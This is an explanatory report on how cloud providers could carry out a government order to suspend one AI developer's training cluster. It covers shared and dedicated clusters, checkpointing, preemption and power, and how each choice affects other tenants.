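# Effects on other customers when a cloud provider suspends one developer's AI cluster

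## What does it mean to suspend one customer's AI cluster, and who else could be affected?

A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out the computers in them. AI developers often rent because building a large facility costs so much up front, and the same provider may serve thousands of other customers, or tenants. Suppose a government agency tells a provider to stop one developer's training run, the weeks-long computation that produces a new AI model, within a few hours. The provider has to find the right machines and choose a way to stop them while still serving everyone else. "Suspension" here means any action by the provider that stops a customer's computing, whether or not the work can later resume. A "collateral effect" is a loss or degradation of service for anyone other than the suspended customer.

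Cloud providers already have the basic means to suspend a customer's AI cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examines how providers could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, rates revoking a customer's access as highly feasible because a provider controls its hardware both physically and through software. It also mentions milder steps, such as turning off one workload or reducing the computing power a customer gets. Legal authority is less settled. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that the United States has no federal regime for halting AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct its orders at companies that operate AI systems and sell access to them. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*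 (2026).

No cloud provider is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run (one aimed at a model among the most capable in the world) on a government's order. The closest evidence comes from engineering documents, outages, seizures of shared hosting and disturbances on the electricity grid, all of which are only partly comparable to such an order.

### The layers of a cloud

*Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* lists the parts of one AI data centre, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The site has three buildings with a total of 1.2 million square feet under roof, and its power runs through 120 miles of medium-voltage underground cable. The chips are packed so densely that air cooling can't remove enough heat, so pipes carry cold liquid into the servers and hot water out to 172 large fans, which cool it for reuse.

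A cluster is a group of computers linked so that they can work on one task together. In an AI data centre, each of these computers, called a server, holds several GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once and do most of the computation in training and running AI models. Servers stand in racks, and each Fairwater rack connects 72 GPUs so closely that they behave like one giant chip. A fast cluster network, separate from the ordinary data-centre network, joins the racks and carries traffic between the GPUs of a training job. Storage for the Wisconsin site is in a separate facility as long as five football fields, and a wide-area network links the site to others.

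The provider manages all this hardware through the control plane, the software that handles identity, permissions, quotas, and creating and deleting resources. When a tenant asks for another machine, or the provider withdraws one, the request goes through the control plane.

Tenants can share almost any of these layers. Microsoft says a typical cloud data centre runs many small, unrelated workloads such as websites, email and business applications, whereas Fairwater works as one supercomputer. OpenAI is among the users of Microsoft's AI data centres. A "failure domain" is the set of machines or services that stop together when one component is lost. Two customers may rent entirely separate GPUs and still be in the same failure domain, because one chiller cools both sets of servers or one control plane checks both customers' passwords.

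AI work increasingly runs in clouds shared by many tenants, because GPUs are too expensive to leave idle. *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers and tenants in these clouds withhold information from each other. Providers keep network layout and job placement private, partly for commercial reasons, and tenants do not reveal how their programs communicate or what they need. The paper focuses on the resulting inefficiency, but the missing information also matters when a provider suspends a developer's cluster. The provider knows which machines the developer rents but may not know what each one is doing. Other tenants cannot tell whether they share a switch or a storage system with the developer, so they have little chance to prepare.

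How much the provider can see also depends on what it sells. On a managed platform, the provider's service launches and scales the training job. A developer that rents bare machines assigns its own jobs to them and handles its own failures, so the provider's most obvious option is to act on the machines themselves.

### Training and inference

A training job is a program that runs on many synchronized GPUs to build or improve a model. For a language model, the job repeatedly predicts what comes next in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model slightly. The GPUs have to exchange results continually, so the job is easily interrupted. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of such jobs, training often lasts weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs, and the failure of a single GPU can halt all of it.

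Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Each request is short and mostly independent of the others, so an operator can run many copies of the model and send users to another copy when one breaks. Users notice within seconds when inference stops. A developer whose training stops for an hour loses time and money, but people outside the company may not notice.

Training and inference look different to a provider even if it doesn't read the customer's code. Heim and colleagues list the signs of frontier training as of 2024: tens of thousands of chips, fairly constant use of them, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little internet traffic. They expected providers to be able to recognise large training and inference workloads from such signs, but judged that providers could not identify a particular model without looking at customers' code or data.

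Reinforcement learning combines training with something very like inference. The model produces answers on one part of the cluster, the answers are scored, and another part updates the model using the scores. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes RobustRL, a system in which the machines that generate answers can keep working while the learning machines recover from a fault. A provider that stopped only the learning machines in such a system would halt the model's improvement but leave a good part of the job running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training (refining a model after its main training) as separate capacities that an authority might need. An order to "stop training", with no further detail, leaves the provider to guess which of these it covers.

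Large training jobs often stop for ordinary reasons. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from such stops, cites 678 unexpected interruptions in one training deployment of about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers also end jobs on purpose. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, reports that they do so when the model stops improving and they return to an earlier version, when a new idea doesn't produce results quickly, or when a more important job needs the machines. This is mildly reassuring for other customers, since providers evidently cope with training jobs that end abruptly. But after a routine stop, the machines are usually running again fairly soon, with help from the developer's engineers. After an ordered suspension, a whole cluster may go idle at once and stay idle, and the developer may be contesting the order.

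### Pausing, killing and cutting the power

The word "suspend" covers three different acts. *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*, Google Cloud's guide to its rented machines, compares suspending a machine to closing a laptop's lid, stopping it to shutting the laptop down, and resetting it to holding down the power button. A reset would not carry out a suspension order, because the machine starts up again immediately. The laptop comparison is helpful, but a training job involves thousands of machines that must all be suspended at the same point in the work.

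Pausing means stopping the job with its state saved, so that it can later continue from the same place. Google Cloud does not offer its suspend feature for machines with GPUs attached. Documentation from the chipmaker NVIDIA describes saving and restoring virtual machines (software-defined computers that run on physical servers) with certain GPU arrangements, under strict conditions if the machine is to resume on different hardware. For a large training job, the practical way to pause is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state from which it can restart. On rented machines, the developer's own training software writes the checkpoint, so a clean pause normally needs the developer's cooperation, or at least a checkpoint routine that the developer set up in advance.

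WeChat-YATT, an existing system that the RLOps survey also covers, comes close to what an ordered pause would require. It tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services need the training machines back, and it can resume training on a different number of GPUs. But its operator plans to reclaim the machines and has software built for the purpose, which is easier than suspending an unwilling tenant.

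Pausing, the gentlest form of suspension, begins with saving a checkpoint of the model. Checkpoints of large models are very big, so saving one takes time and sends a burst of traffic into storage that other tenants may be using. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery from failures, identifies the storage network as a possible bottleneck, since it often has less capacity than the network used for training.

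Killing the job means ending its programs or shutting down its machines without waiting for a new checkpoint. Google Cloud gives an ordinary machine up to 120 seconds to shut down cleanly, and gives 30 seconds to the cheaper machines it sells on condition that it may reclaim them. That may well be too little time to save a frontier model's state. Older checkpoints survive as long as the storage does. PHOENIX says that a new job usually loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since, and that the old job may have written checkpoints only once every 1,000 steps or so. Whether killing the job is reversible therefore depends on details that whoever writes the order could easily overlook, such as whether the machines are stopped or deleted. On Google Cloud, stopping a machine keeps its attached disks, while deleting it also removes the attached resources.

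Cutting the power means disconnecting the electricity to a server, a rack or a hall. It doesn't rely on any software, which could matter if the provider did not trust the software, but any data not already in storage is lost. The effect on other customers depends on the wiring, because a switch may feed a single rack or a whole hall, including every tenant in it. Barnett and colleagues call it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that remain inside data centres, but their judgement doesn't cover whether other computers in the building would keep running.

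### Who else could be affected

Other customers' AI jobs are the most exposed, because they use the same kinds of equipment as the suspended cluster. Even a brief fault sets back a training job, and the loss is easy to estimate. If a job on N GPUs saves a checkpoint every T hours and takes R hours to restart, a fault at a random moment wastes on average N × (T/2 + R) GPU-hours. FFTrainer cites start-up times of 1,000 seconds just to re-establish communication among 2,048 GPUs. With hourly checkpoints, even a one-second network fault would then waste an average of about 1,600 GPU-hours for a job of that size. Inference jobs lose much less work in the same fault, but their users see errors or slow answers straight away.

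Ordinary enterprise services (the websites, email and business applications that fill a typical cloud data centre) are a much larger and more varied group. They rarely need a cluster network, so a fault there should not affect them, but they do need storage, the control plane and electricity. Government workloads can depend on the same things, and Heim and colleagues count government agencies among the customers of AI compute providers. The technical fault would be the same for an agency as for a shop, but people may have no alternative when a public service fails.

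A suspension could also affect the developer's own users. Some use its models directly, while others may use them unknowingly through another company's software. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for something like a kill switch in their contracts, and that embedded AI leaves them unsure who controls it. The loss of the developer's existing products is a side effect if an authority wants only to stop the training of a new model, but it is the purpose of the order if the authority wants to take a dangerous model out of use.

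### Three routes of harm

Harm can reach these groups by disturbance, by overreach or by dependence.

Disturbance occurs when the sudden end of a very large job changes the load on a system that other customers share. In a data centre, that system may be storage, a network, a cooling loop or an electricity supply. The effect is similar to turning off a tap in an old house and making the shower run hot, because both draw on the same pipes. The provider can cause this kind of harm even if it suspends exactly the right machines.

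Overreach occurs when the suspension itself covers too much. A provider may revoke an account that holds the developer's public products as well as its training job, or disconnect a rack that another tenant partly occupies. This often happens because whoever takes the action cannot separate the intended targets from everyone else. When a US directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, the company could not tell its users apart by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew the models from everyone.

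Suspending a developer's cluster can also affect others who depend on the developer's model. When the model goes offline, software that calls it loses that service, and businesses relying on the software can lose trade, even if the suspension stops only the intended cluster and leaves shared infrastructure undamaged.

Spare capacity and a gradual shutdown reduce disturbance, and good records of which machine does what reduce overreach. These measures don't help with dependence, for which customers need notice and a substitute. A physically separate cluster reserved for one developer, with its own network, storage and power, would remove most of the opportunities for disturbance and overreach, but every business that relied on that developer's models would still be just as exposed.

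## How separate are the supercomputers built for one AI developer?

A dedicated cluster is a group of linked GPUs reserved for one customer. Providers have built such clusters for leading AI developers since at least 2020. They should be the easiest clusters to suspend without affecting other customers, because no one else runs programs on them. But the storage, management software and cooling plant that support the GPUs can still be shared with other customers.

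In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer built "exclusively for OpenAI". It combined 10,000 GPUs with over 285,000 CPU cores, and each GPU server had a network connection that could carry 400 gigabits per second. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. The machine was hosted in Azure, Microsoft's public cloud, and Microsoft presented access to Azure's other services as one of its benefits. Customers with smaller needs could rent the same kinds of chips and networks through Azure. The exclusivity seems to have meant mostly that Microsoft set aside certain machines for OpenAI. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI had its own cloud, with separate storage and management software.

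### Fairwater's single network

Fairwater is Microsoft's current design for very large AI sites, and also the name of its Wisconsin site. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft brought the first facility's equipment online in April 2026 and announced in June that the facility was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). A second facility next door is due in 2028. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes each site as having three main parts: a two-storey hall for the GPUs, a separate air-cooled building for storage and CPUs, and a cooling plant.

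Each site joins all its GPUs in what Microsoft calls a single flat network. Data can pass between any two GPUs through only a few switches, so one job can spread across the whole hall. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft build networks of this kind. The engineers can split each GPU's connection of 800 gigabits per second into eight links of 100 gigabits, each leading to a different switch, which creates eight parallel networks, or planes. A switch that could handle 64 connections at the higher speed can handle 512 at the lower one, with half leading down to the GPUs and half leading up to a second tier of switches. Each second-tier switch connects to 512 first-tier switches, so two tiers are enough to join 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs.

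Microsoft has not published Fairwater's full layout. Lockwood infers that its network is split into planes, because two tiers of existing switches could not otherwise connect more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists Fairwater among the sites that use MRC, the protocol that spreads each data transfer across the planes.

In a full network of this design, every second-tier switch connects to every group of GPUs in its plane. A provider that turned off second-tier switches to isolate one developer would therefore reduce capacity for everyone on the network. To avoid that, it would have to cut the developer off at its servers or the switches they connect to.

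Araujo and colleagues mention supercomputers that run multiple training jobs at once, and OpenAI says that jobs sharing a cluster do not affect one another's performance. The paper gives that claim some support. In one test, the engineers forced a stream of data onto a path already in use, and the protocol moved the original stream elsewhere with no visible loss of speed. When a second-tier switch stopped forwarding data during a training job on 75,000 GPUs, the job slowed briefly and then recovered. Restarting the switch did not affect the job.

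Neither case involved a huge job ending beside another customer's. But when a job ends, its traffic stops, so a suspension seems unlikely to harm other customers through congestion on the cluster network.

### Storage, cooling and power at Fairwater

Fairwater's storage is harder to assign to one customer than its GPUs are. The Wisconsin storage building supports the AI cluster, but it runs a version of Azure's own storage service. Microsoft says that this service pools capacity across thousands of storage machines and hundreds of thousands of drives, and that it can provide millions of accounts through which customers reach their storage. Software separates one customer's data from another's, so there may be no set of drives that belongs only to OpenAI. Microsoft could close OpenAI's storage accounts without affecting anyone else's, but unplugging drives would be far riskier because they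 might also hold other customers' data.

All customers in the GPU hall share one cooling system. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the AI servers at the Atlanta site connect to a closed, facility-wide system, and a single chiller plant removes the heat. Microsoft doesn't say whether operators can shut off the liquid in one area while it keeps flowing elsewhere.

Electricity reaches the GPUs in large blocks. Each Atlanta rack can draw about 140 kilowatts and each row 1,360 kilowatts, so a row has nine or ten racks. With up to 72 GPUs per rack, a row can hold roughly 700, and more than one customer may be using them.

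Atlanta's GPUs also lack some of the usual protection against power failures. Microsoft left out on-site generation, uninterruptible power supplies (UPS, the batteries that carry servers through a short power cut) and dual-corded distribution, which gives each server two separate feeds, and relies instead on a dependable local grid. Microsoft says the site achieves 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, for the price of 99.9%, which would allow nearly nine hours.

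With no second power feed or battery, all the GPU servers behind a breaker stop at once when it opens, whichever customers are using them. Microsoft mentions leaving out this equipment only for GPUs, so the storage and ordinary servers in Atlanta may be better protected.

The Wisconsin site seems to have a different arrangement. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports backup generators visible beside the first building. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. Images alone can't show which machines the generators supply.

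### One job across several states

The AI wide-area network, or AI WAN, is the fibre-optic network that connects the Fairwater sites to one another, to Microsoft's older AI supercomputers and to the rest of Azure. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for it, some newly built and some bought years earlier. Microsoft reserves the network for AI work, but not for any one customer.

The AI WAN is designed to let a single training job use several sites. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says training the largest models now takes more infrastructure than even two data centres can offer. Microsoft spread the sites out because it could not easily find enough land and power in one place.

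A suspension order that named only the Wisconsin site could therefore also affect the Atlanta site. The parts of a synchronised job have to wait for one another, so the Atlanta GPUs might sit idle until the developer reorganised the work. Or the developer might restart the job in Atlanta from a checkpoint, and the order would then have moved the training run without ending it.

### Built for one job, used for many

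Microsoft describes Fairwater in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Alistair Speirs, a general manager there, says that the network of sites is "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware". But Microsoft also advertises the sites' "fungibility", meaning that it can move different kinds of AI work among them to keep the GPUs busy. It says the sites support OpenAI, the Microsoft AI Superintelligence Team, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and other AI workloads that it doesn't name.

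Both descriptions could be accurate at different times. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the goal was to combine sites for a large training job. Microsoft would then use the same machines to generate data and run finished models, he said, and no single workload would occupy them forever.

They could also both be accurate, if the largest job doesn't fill the building. Epoch AI estimates that the computers in the first Wisconsin building can draw 369 megawatts. At 140 kilowatts per rack, that is enough for about 2,600 racks, or 190,000 GPUs. The largest training job that Araujo and colleagues describe used 75,000 GPUs, which would leave more than half of the building free for other work.

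The users of Fairwater can therefore change from day to day. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of the Wisconsin site and gives no split between them. Microsoft presumably knows the split, but it would need current records, because last month's list of OpenAI's machines might include some that now run Copilot. The same flexibility could protect other users, because Microsoft could move their work off equipment it was about to disconnect if it had enough warning and spare GPUs.

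### Sites with one known user

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is much more separate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists OpenAI as the only user. Crusoe, a data centre developer, has been building the campus, and Oracle owns the chips. In September 2026 an Oracle executive said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operating by early November. Together, the eight buildings can supply 824 megawatts to their computers, or 103 megawatts each.

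This division into buildings should help to contain a fault. Epoch AI's satellite record shows chillers being installed beside one building after another, which suggests that each building has its own cooling equipment. Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility, so the effect of a suspension order would depend on which company received it. Oracle could presumably stop particular machines through software, while the facility's operator could probably act only on the power and cooling, which would affect many machines at once.

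The campus has two substations, one of 200 megawatts and a newer one of 1 gigawatt, and its own 350-megawatt gas-fired power plant. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Oracle has called the plant a backup source, because the site draws mainly on the regional grid. The plant could supply only about 42% of the power the computers need at full load, before counting cooling.

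Crusoe is building two more data centres for Microsoft next to OpenAI's campus in Abilene, along with a separate 900-megawatt power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the new data centres will have 672 megawatts of power for computing in late 2027. Having two power plants would make the campuses somewhat independent of each other, but neither account establishes whether the campuses will share a grid connection.

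Amazon has built an even larger site in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The site is part of a joint effort called Project Rainier. It was the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing power in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Anthropic as the only user and estimates that 18 buildings were operating by October. The buildings use Trainium2, an AI chip designed by Amazon, instead of GPUs.

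The New Carlisle buildings rely mainly on outside air for cooling, as Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* also reports, and have no central cooling plant like Fairwater's. A cooling fault in one building would therefore not obviously affect the next. Backup generators stand around the buildings.

A campus reserved for Anthropic can be used both to train Claude and to run it for users. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) describes all of the site's chips as dedicated to training and running Claude, and SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) also reports that the campus would host both kinds of work. If Amazon shut down the whole campus to stop one training run, no other tenant would lose its chips, but people using Claude might lose the service.

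The Indiana campus is also only part of Project Rainier, which Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS's Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* describes as one "EC2 UltraCluster" spanning several sites in the United States. EC2 is Amazon's service for renting machines to ordinary customers. The name suggests that the same software manages Anthropic's chips and other customers' machines, though it doesn't prove it.

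Google's arrangement is different because Google is both the provider and the developer. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, draws on a very large computing fleet that the parent company owns, much of it Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI notes that Google does not allocate all of this capacity to DeepMind, and it also lists Google among the providers that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google were ordered to stop a DeepMind training run, it would have to separate the laboratory's work from the rest of its business, and perhaps from the work of rival developers. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepMind cover its use of the fleet as a whole, so they can't show whether any single TPU site has only one user.

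### Which layers are exclusive

The table below compares the three sites layer by layer. "Exclusive" means one developer is the only known user of a layer, "shared" means several users depend on it, and "undisclosed" means the public descriptions don't show which applies. Some entries are inferences from satellite images or from a site having only one known user.

| Layer | Fairwater (Microsoft) | Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) |
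|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs or other AI chips | Shared by OpenAI, Microsoft's AI teams and Copilot; split undisclosed | Exclusive | Exclusive |
| Cluster network | Shared; one flat network at each site | Exclusive (inferred) | Exclusive (inferred) |
| Storage | Undisclosed; a separate building that runs Azure's storage service | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Wide-area network | Shared with other Azure AI sites | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the cluster spans several sites |
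| Control plane | Undisclosed; the sites are integrated with Azure | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the cluster is part of EC2 |
| Cooling | Shared; one system for the whole facility | Exclusive (inferred); chillers beside each building | Exclusive (inferred); mostly outside air |
| Substation | Shared by the site's users (inferred) | Exclusive for now (inferred); any future link to Microsoft's campus undisclosed | Undisclosed |

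At Abilene and New Carlisle, the exclusive layers are mostly those that are visible from above or described in announcements. Storage, the wide-area network and the control plane are undisclosed at both sites, and a suspension would be most likely to affect the provider's customers in other places through these layers. The "exclusive" entries are also less certain than they look, because Epoch AI identifies a site's users from public evidence, and satellite images can't show a small tenant with a few racks.

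### What "dedicated" guarantees

A dedicated cluster runs no other customer's programs, so shutting it down won't stop another tenant's job, as long as the provider has the right list of machines and acts only on those. At a site with one user, the provider can shut down a whole building without working out who is using which rack.

That guarantee covers a customer, not a particular job. If the developer's products run on the same cluster as a new model, stopping the whole cluster would still go well beyond an order aimed at that model alone.

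A developer with exclusive use of its chips may still share management software with other customers. Suppose New Carlisle uses the same control plane as the rest of EC2, and Amazon revokes Anthropic's access there. Other customers' machines should keep running, but an engineer's mistake in the shared system could affect businesses with no equipment near Indiana.

A site dedicated to one developer may also go to another company later. The land next to OpenAI's Abilene campus was originally meant for an OpenAI and Oracle expansion. NVIDIA and Meta were reportedly interested in it before Microsoft took it. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's withdrawal as evidence that plans can change even after construction has begun. An authority that relied on an old announcement could send its order to the wrong provider or have the wrong customer's machines turned off.

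How separate OpenAI's computing is from other customers' depends on the site. OpenAI is the only known user of Abilene, in Texas, but it shares the infrastructure at Fairwater, in Wisconsin, with Microsoft's teams. If an authority ordered a halt to all of OpenAI's training, Oracle could shut down whole buildings at Abilene with little direct risk to other tenants. At Fairwater, Microsoft would have to pick out OpenAI's machines on a network that might also be running Copilot.

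## What is different when the training job runs in a shared pool of GPUs?

In a shared pool, software called a scheduler decides which GPUs run each customer's or team's jobs, and changes the assignments as demand changes. The provider can identify a dedicated cluster's machines from the customer's contract, but in a shared pool it needs the scheduler's current records. But operators of shared pools already have software for interrupting jobs, which they routinely do to make room for more urgent ones.

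Many published accounts of shared pools come from companies that divide their own GPUs among their teams. These accounts are useful for understanding how a job is stopped, but less useful for understanding who may use the freed machines, because a cloud provider also has contracts to honour.

### Quotas, priorities and preemption

*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes the shared pool at Runway, a developer of video-generation models. Each team has a quota of GPUs that it can always claim. When a team leaves part of its quota idle, a shared queue can borrow those GPUs. In one example, three teams have quotas of 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but use only 64, 24 and none, so the shared queue can borrow 64. If a team wants its GPUs back, the scheduler preempts jobs on borrowed GPUs (stops them to make room for other jobs) until it has freed enough. It stops the lowest-priority jobs first and,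 among jobs of equal priority, the one that has run for the shortest time.

Work that can tolerate less delay tends to get higher priority. When Google tested its scheduling software on 130,000 machines, inference for live users had the highest priority, followed by training and then data preparation, according to Massri and Różacki (2025) in *How Google Does It*. Training can typically wait for minutes but online inference only for seconds, according to *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing GPUs among language models.

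Training is therefore among the easier kinds of work to preempt, at least technically. But a frontier run may have high priority. Runway, for example, keeps critical training runs in reserved queues, where borrowers cannot preempt them. A provider carrying out a suspension order would have to override such protection, because the scheduler would normally evict almost everyone else's jobs first.

The GPUs in a large training job must work in step, so the scheduler starts the job only when it can supply all of them, which is called gang scheduling. In the standard arrangement that *RingStitch* (2026) models, the job then keeps every GPU until it finishes. Most work in a pool doesn't need gang scheduling. In a production cluster of 2,296 GPUs that *GFS* (2025) used for its tests, only 8.66% of high-priority tasks and 27.26% of interruptible ones did. Many waiting jobs could therefore start on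 a few freed GPUs, while the largest might have to wait for a whole block.

### A clean preemption, step by step

The provider first identifies the machines running the job. If its own scheduler placed the job, it can look them up. But many developers rent machines and run their own scheduler. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers reserve large groups of linked GPUs and manage them with Slurm, a widely used scheduler (AWS, 2026). In that case, the provider can see which machines the customer has, but it may need the customer's records to tell which ones are running the training job.

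The next step is the checkpoint, for which all the GPUs have to stop at the same point in the work, or the saved pieces won't fit together. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft's worldwide scheduling service for AI jobs, also called Singularity, could do this without the developer's help. The service placed a layer of software between each program and its GPU, so it could track what the GPU's memory held and which messages were still in transit. When the scheduler needed to stop a job, the job's programs passed the request along with data they were already exchanging. Once all of them had acknowledged it, they stopped together, which for large models happened at the end of a training step. Singularity then copied the state of both the GPUs and the ordinary processors to storage, and the job could resume at the same instruction on other machines, even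 in another region.

In Microsoft's tests, moving a job this way took between 28 and 141 seconds. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and ran on 32 GPUs. Copying data to and from storage took about 70% of the time needed to move that model. A frontier model today could be hundreds of times larger.

Singularity's method would suit an ordered pause well, because an unwilling developer could not block it by leaving out a checkpoint routine. But current pools often rely on each job to save its own checkpoints. Runway, for example, expects anyone who borrows GPUs to save often, shut down gracefully and know how to restart.

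The provider then releases the GPUs by ending the programs and marking the machines as free. Software can do this quickly. At the busiest point of Google's test, the scheduler preempted work on 39,000 machines in 93 seconds. These workloads were simulated, and real jobs take longer to clear. At Runway, a replacement job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start after a preemption begins, partly because programs get time to shut down and partly because one preemption can set off others.

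Two features of ordinary schedulers could undo this step. First, lowering a team's quota doesn't necessarily stop its running jobs. In Runway's system, a lower quota takes effect only when new jobs compete for the space, so the training run might still be going the day after a provider cut the developer's quota to zero. Second, a preempted job normally returns to the queue, as *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) notes. In Google's test, the scheduler restarted preempted training jobs as soon as machines became free. A suspended job would also restart unless the provider put a hold on it.

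Before another customer can use the machines, the provider has to erase their memory and local drives, which may contain the developer's model and data. Until they are erased, the job may still be able to restart on the same machines from files stored there. Afterwards, it can restart only from a checkpoint in separate storage. If the order requires the provider to preserve evidence, or to keep the job ready for a quick restart, the provider may have to leave the machines idle instead of erasing them and giving them to other customers.

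Finally, the provider reassigns the GPUs, though the freed machines may not be ready immediately. Oracle's *GPU Memory Fabric States* lists a state in which a rack is still being set up after recycling and none of its servers are ready. Together AI's *Capacity without conflict* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, recommends automatically testing every server before handing it to a tenant.

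### Saving a two-trillion-parameter model

Suppose a training job holds 20,000 of a pool's 32,000 GPUs, and its model has two trillion parameters. A checkpoint contains more than the model itself, because training can't resume properly without some record of recent adjustments. A common allowance is 14 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 8 for two running averages that the training method keeps. The checkpoint is then

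2,000,000,000,000 × 14 bytes = 28 terabytes (TB).

If the storage can accept 1 TB per second, saving takes 28 seconds. Each GPU has to contribute only 1.4 gigabytes.

Allowing 14 bytes per parameter is reasonable, but some models need more. Shukla and colleagues list an ordinary checkpoint of 24.2 gigabytes for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes per parameter. Their 8-billion-parameter model needed 274 gigabytes, or about 34 bytes per parameter. At 34 bytes per parameter, the two-trillion-parameter model would need 68 terabytes and take 68 seconds to save.

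Storage speed matters more. Massri and Różacki mention a Google storage service with speeds in terabytes per second, so 1 TB per second is realistic for a well-equipped pool. At that speed, saving 28 TB would take 28 seconds, just within the 30-second warning that Google Cloud gives on its cheapest reclaimable machines. If other customers were using the storage and the job got only a tenth of that speed, the save would take 280 seconds, nearly five minutes.

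Waiting for the checkpoint uses much less GPU time than killing the job would waste. A 28-second wait on 20,000 GPUs uses about 156 GPU-hours. If the job saves once an hour and the provider kills it at a random moment, the developer loses half an hour of work on average, or 10,000 GPU-hours. An authority might still refuse to wait if it believed the training was dangerous, but the GPU time used by waiting is little reason to refuse.

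### Splitting one large machine

Other jobs may be running on the same linked hardware as the one the provider has to stop. Google dealt with this in TPU v4, a supercomputer built from its own AI chips and in use since 2020. According to *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), each machine had 4,096 chips in 64 blocks of 64, with one block to a rack. Ordinary cables joined the chips inside a block. Optical switches linked the blocks, using tiny mirrors that could redirect light from one fibre to another within milliseconds.

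A scheduler could therefore choose any free blocks, adjacent or not, and have the switches join them into a "slice" for one job. In the previous generation, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait for 256 idle chips next to one another. The switches also improved security by providing no path for light between slices, so customers on the same supercomputer had separate chip networks. If the provider stopped one slice, the links inside the others would not change.

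The switches could separate only whole blocks of 64 chips. On a sample day in November 2022, 29% of the slices in use had fewer than 64 chips, so several of those jobs could share a block. This hardly matters for a frontier training run, because it would fill many complete blocks.

Google still builds its machines this way. Google Cloud says Ironwood, a later TPU, uses optical switches to connect blocks of 64 chips into systems of up to 9,216 chips. According to the analyst firm NAND Research, the newer TPU 8t, designed for training, comes in groups of 9,600 chips.

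NVIDIA's rack-scale machines divide differently. A 72-GPU rack holds 18 servers, and a fast network called NVLink connects all the GPUs. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* explains how an administrator can split the rack into partitions, for example two of 36 GPUs each. GPUs in one partition can't reach those in the other over NVLink. This split doesn't separate storage or the other networks, including the one that connects the rack to other racks.

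Changing the partitions disrupts running jobs. NVIDIA advises administrators to pause users' jobs first, and the change takes full effect only after the GPUs are reset or their servers are rebooted. A provider that changed the partitions during an emergency to isolate the developer could therefore interrupt the customers it meant to protect. It would do better to leave the partitions alone and stop the servers in the developer's partition.

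Stopping some of the servers in a rack is already normal practice. Oracle's *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud* describes software that can remove one server for repair without affecting jobs on the rest of the rack, and can run several isolated workloads on the same rack. But the freed part of a rack may be awkward to reuse. Oracle's *Creating GPU Memory Clusters* says that nobody can alter a partition once it exists. The customer has to delete it and create a new one, or idle the rack while Oracle makes the change.

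It is less clear how often two customers share one of these racks. NVIDIA gives multi-tenancy as the main reason for partitions. But Oracle links each rack to a customer's top-level account, which suggests that the partitions mostly separate one customer's jobs from each other. AWS rents its version in units of 36 or 72 GPUs. HKU SPACE's *Train and deploy AI models at trillion-parameter scale with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes the smaller unit as a rack of nine servers and the larger as a pair of racks, so even the smaller unit is a full rack. Where providers rent by the rack, a suspension that acts on whole racks is much less likely to affect another customer.

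### Whole servers and shared GPUs

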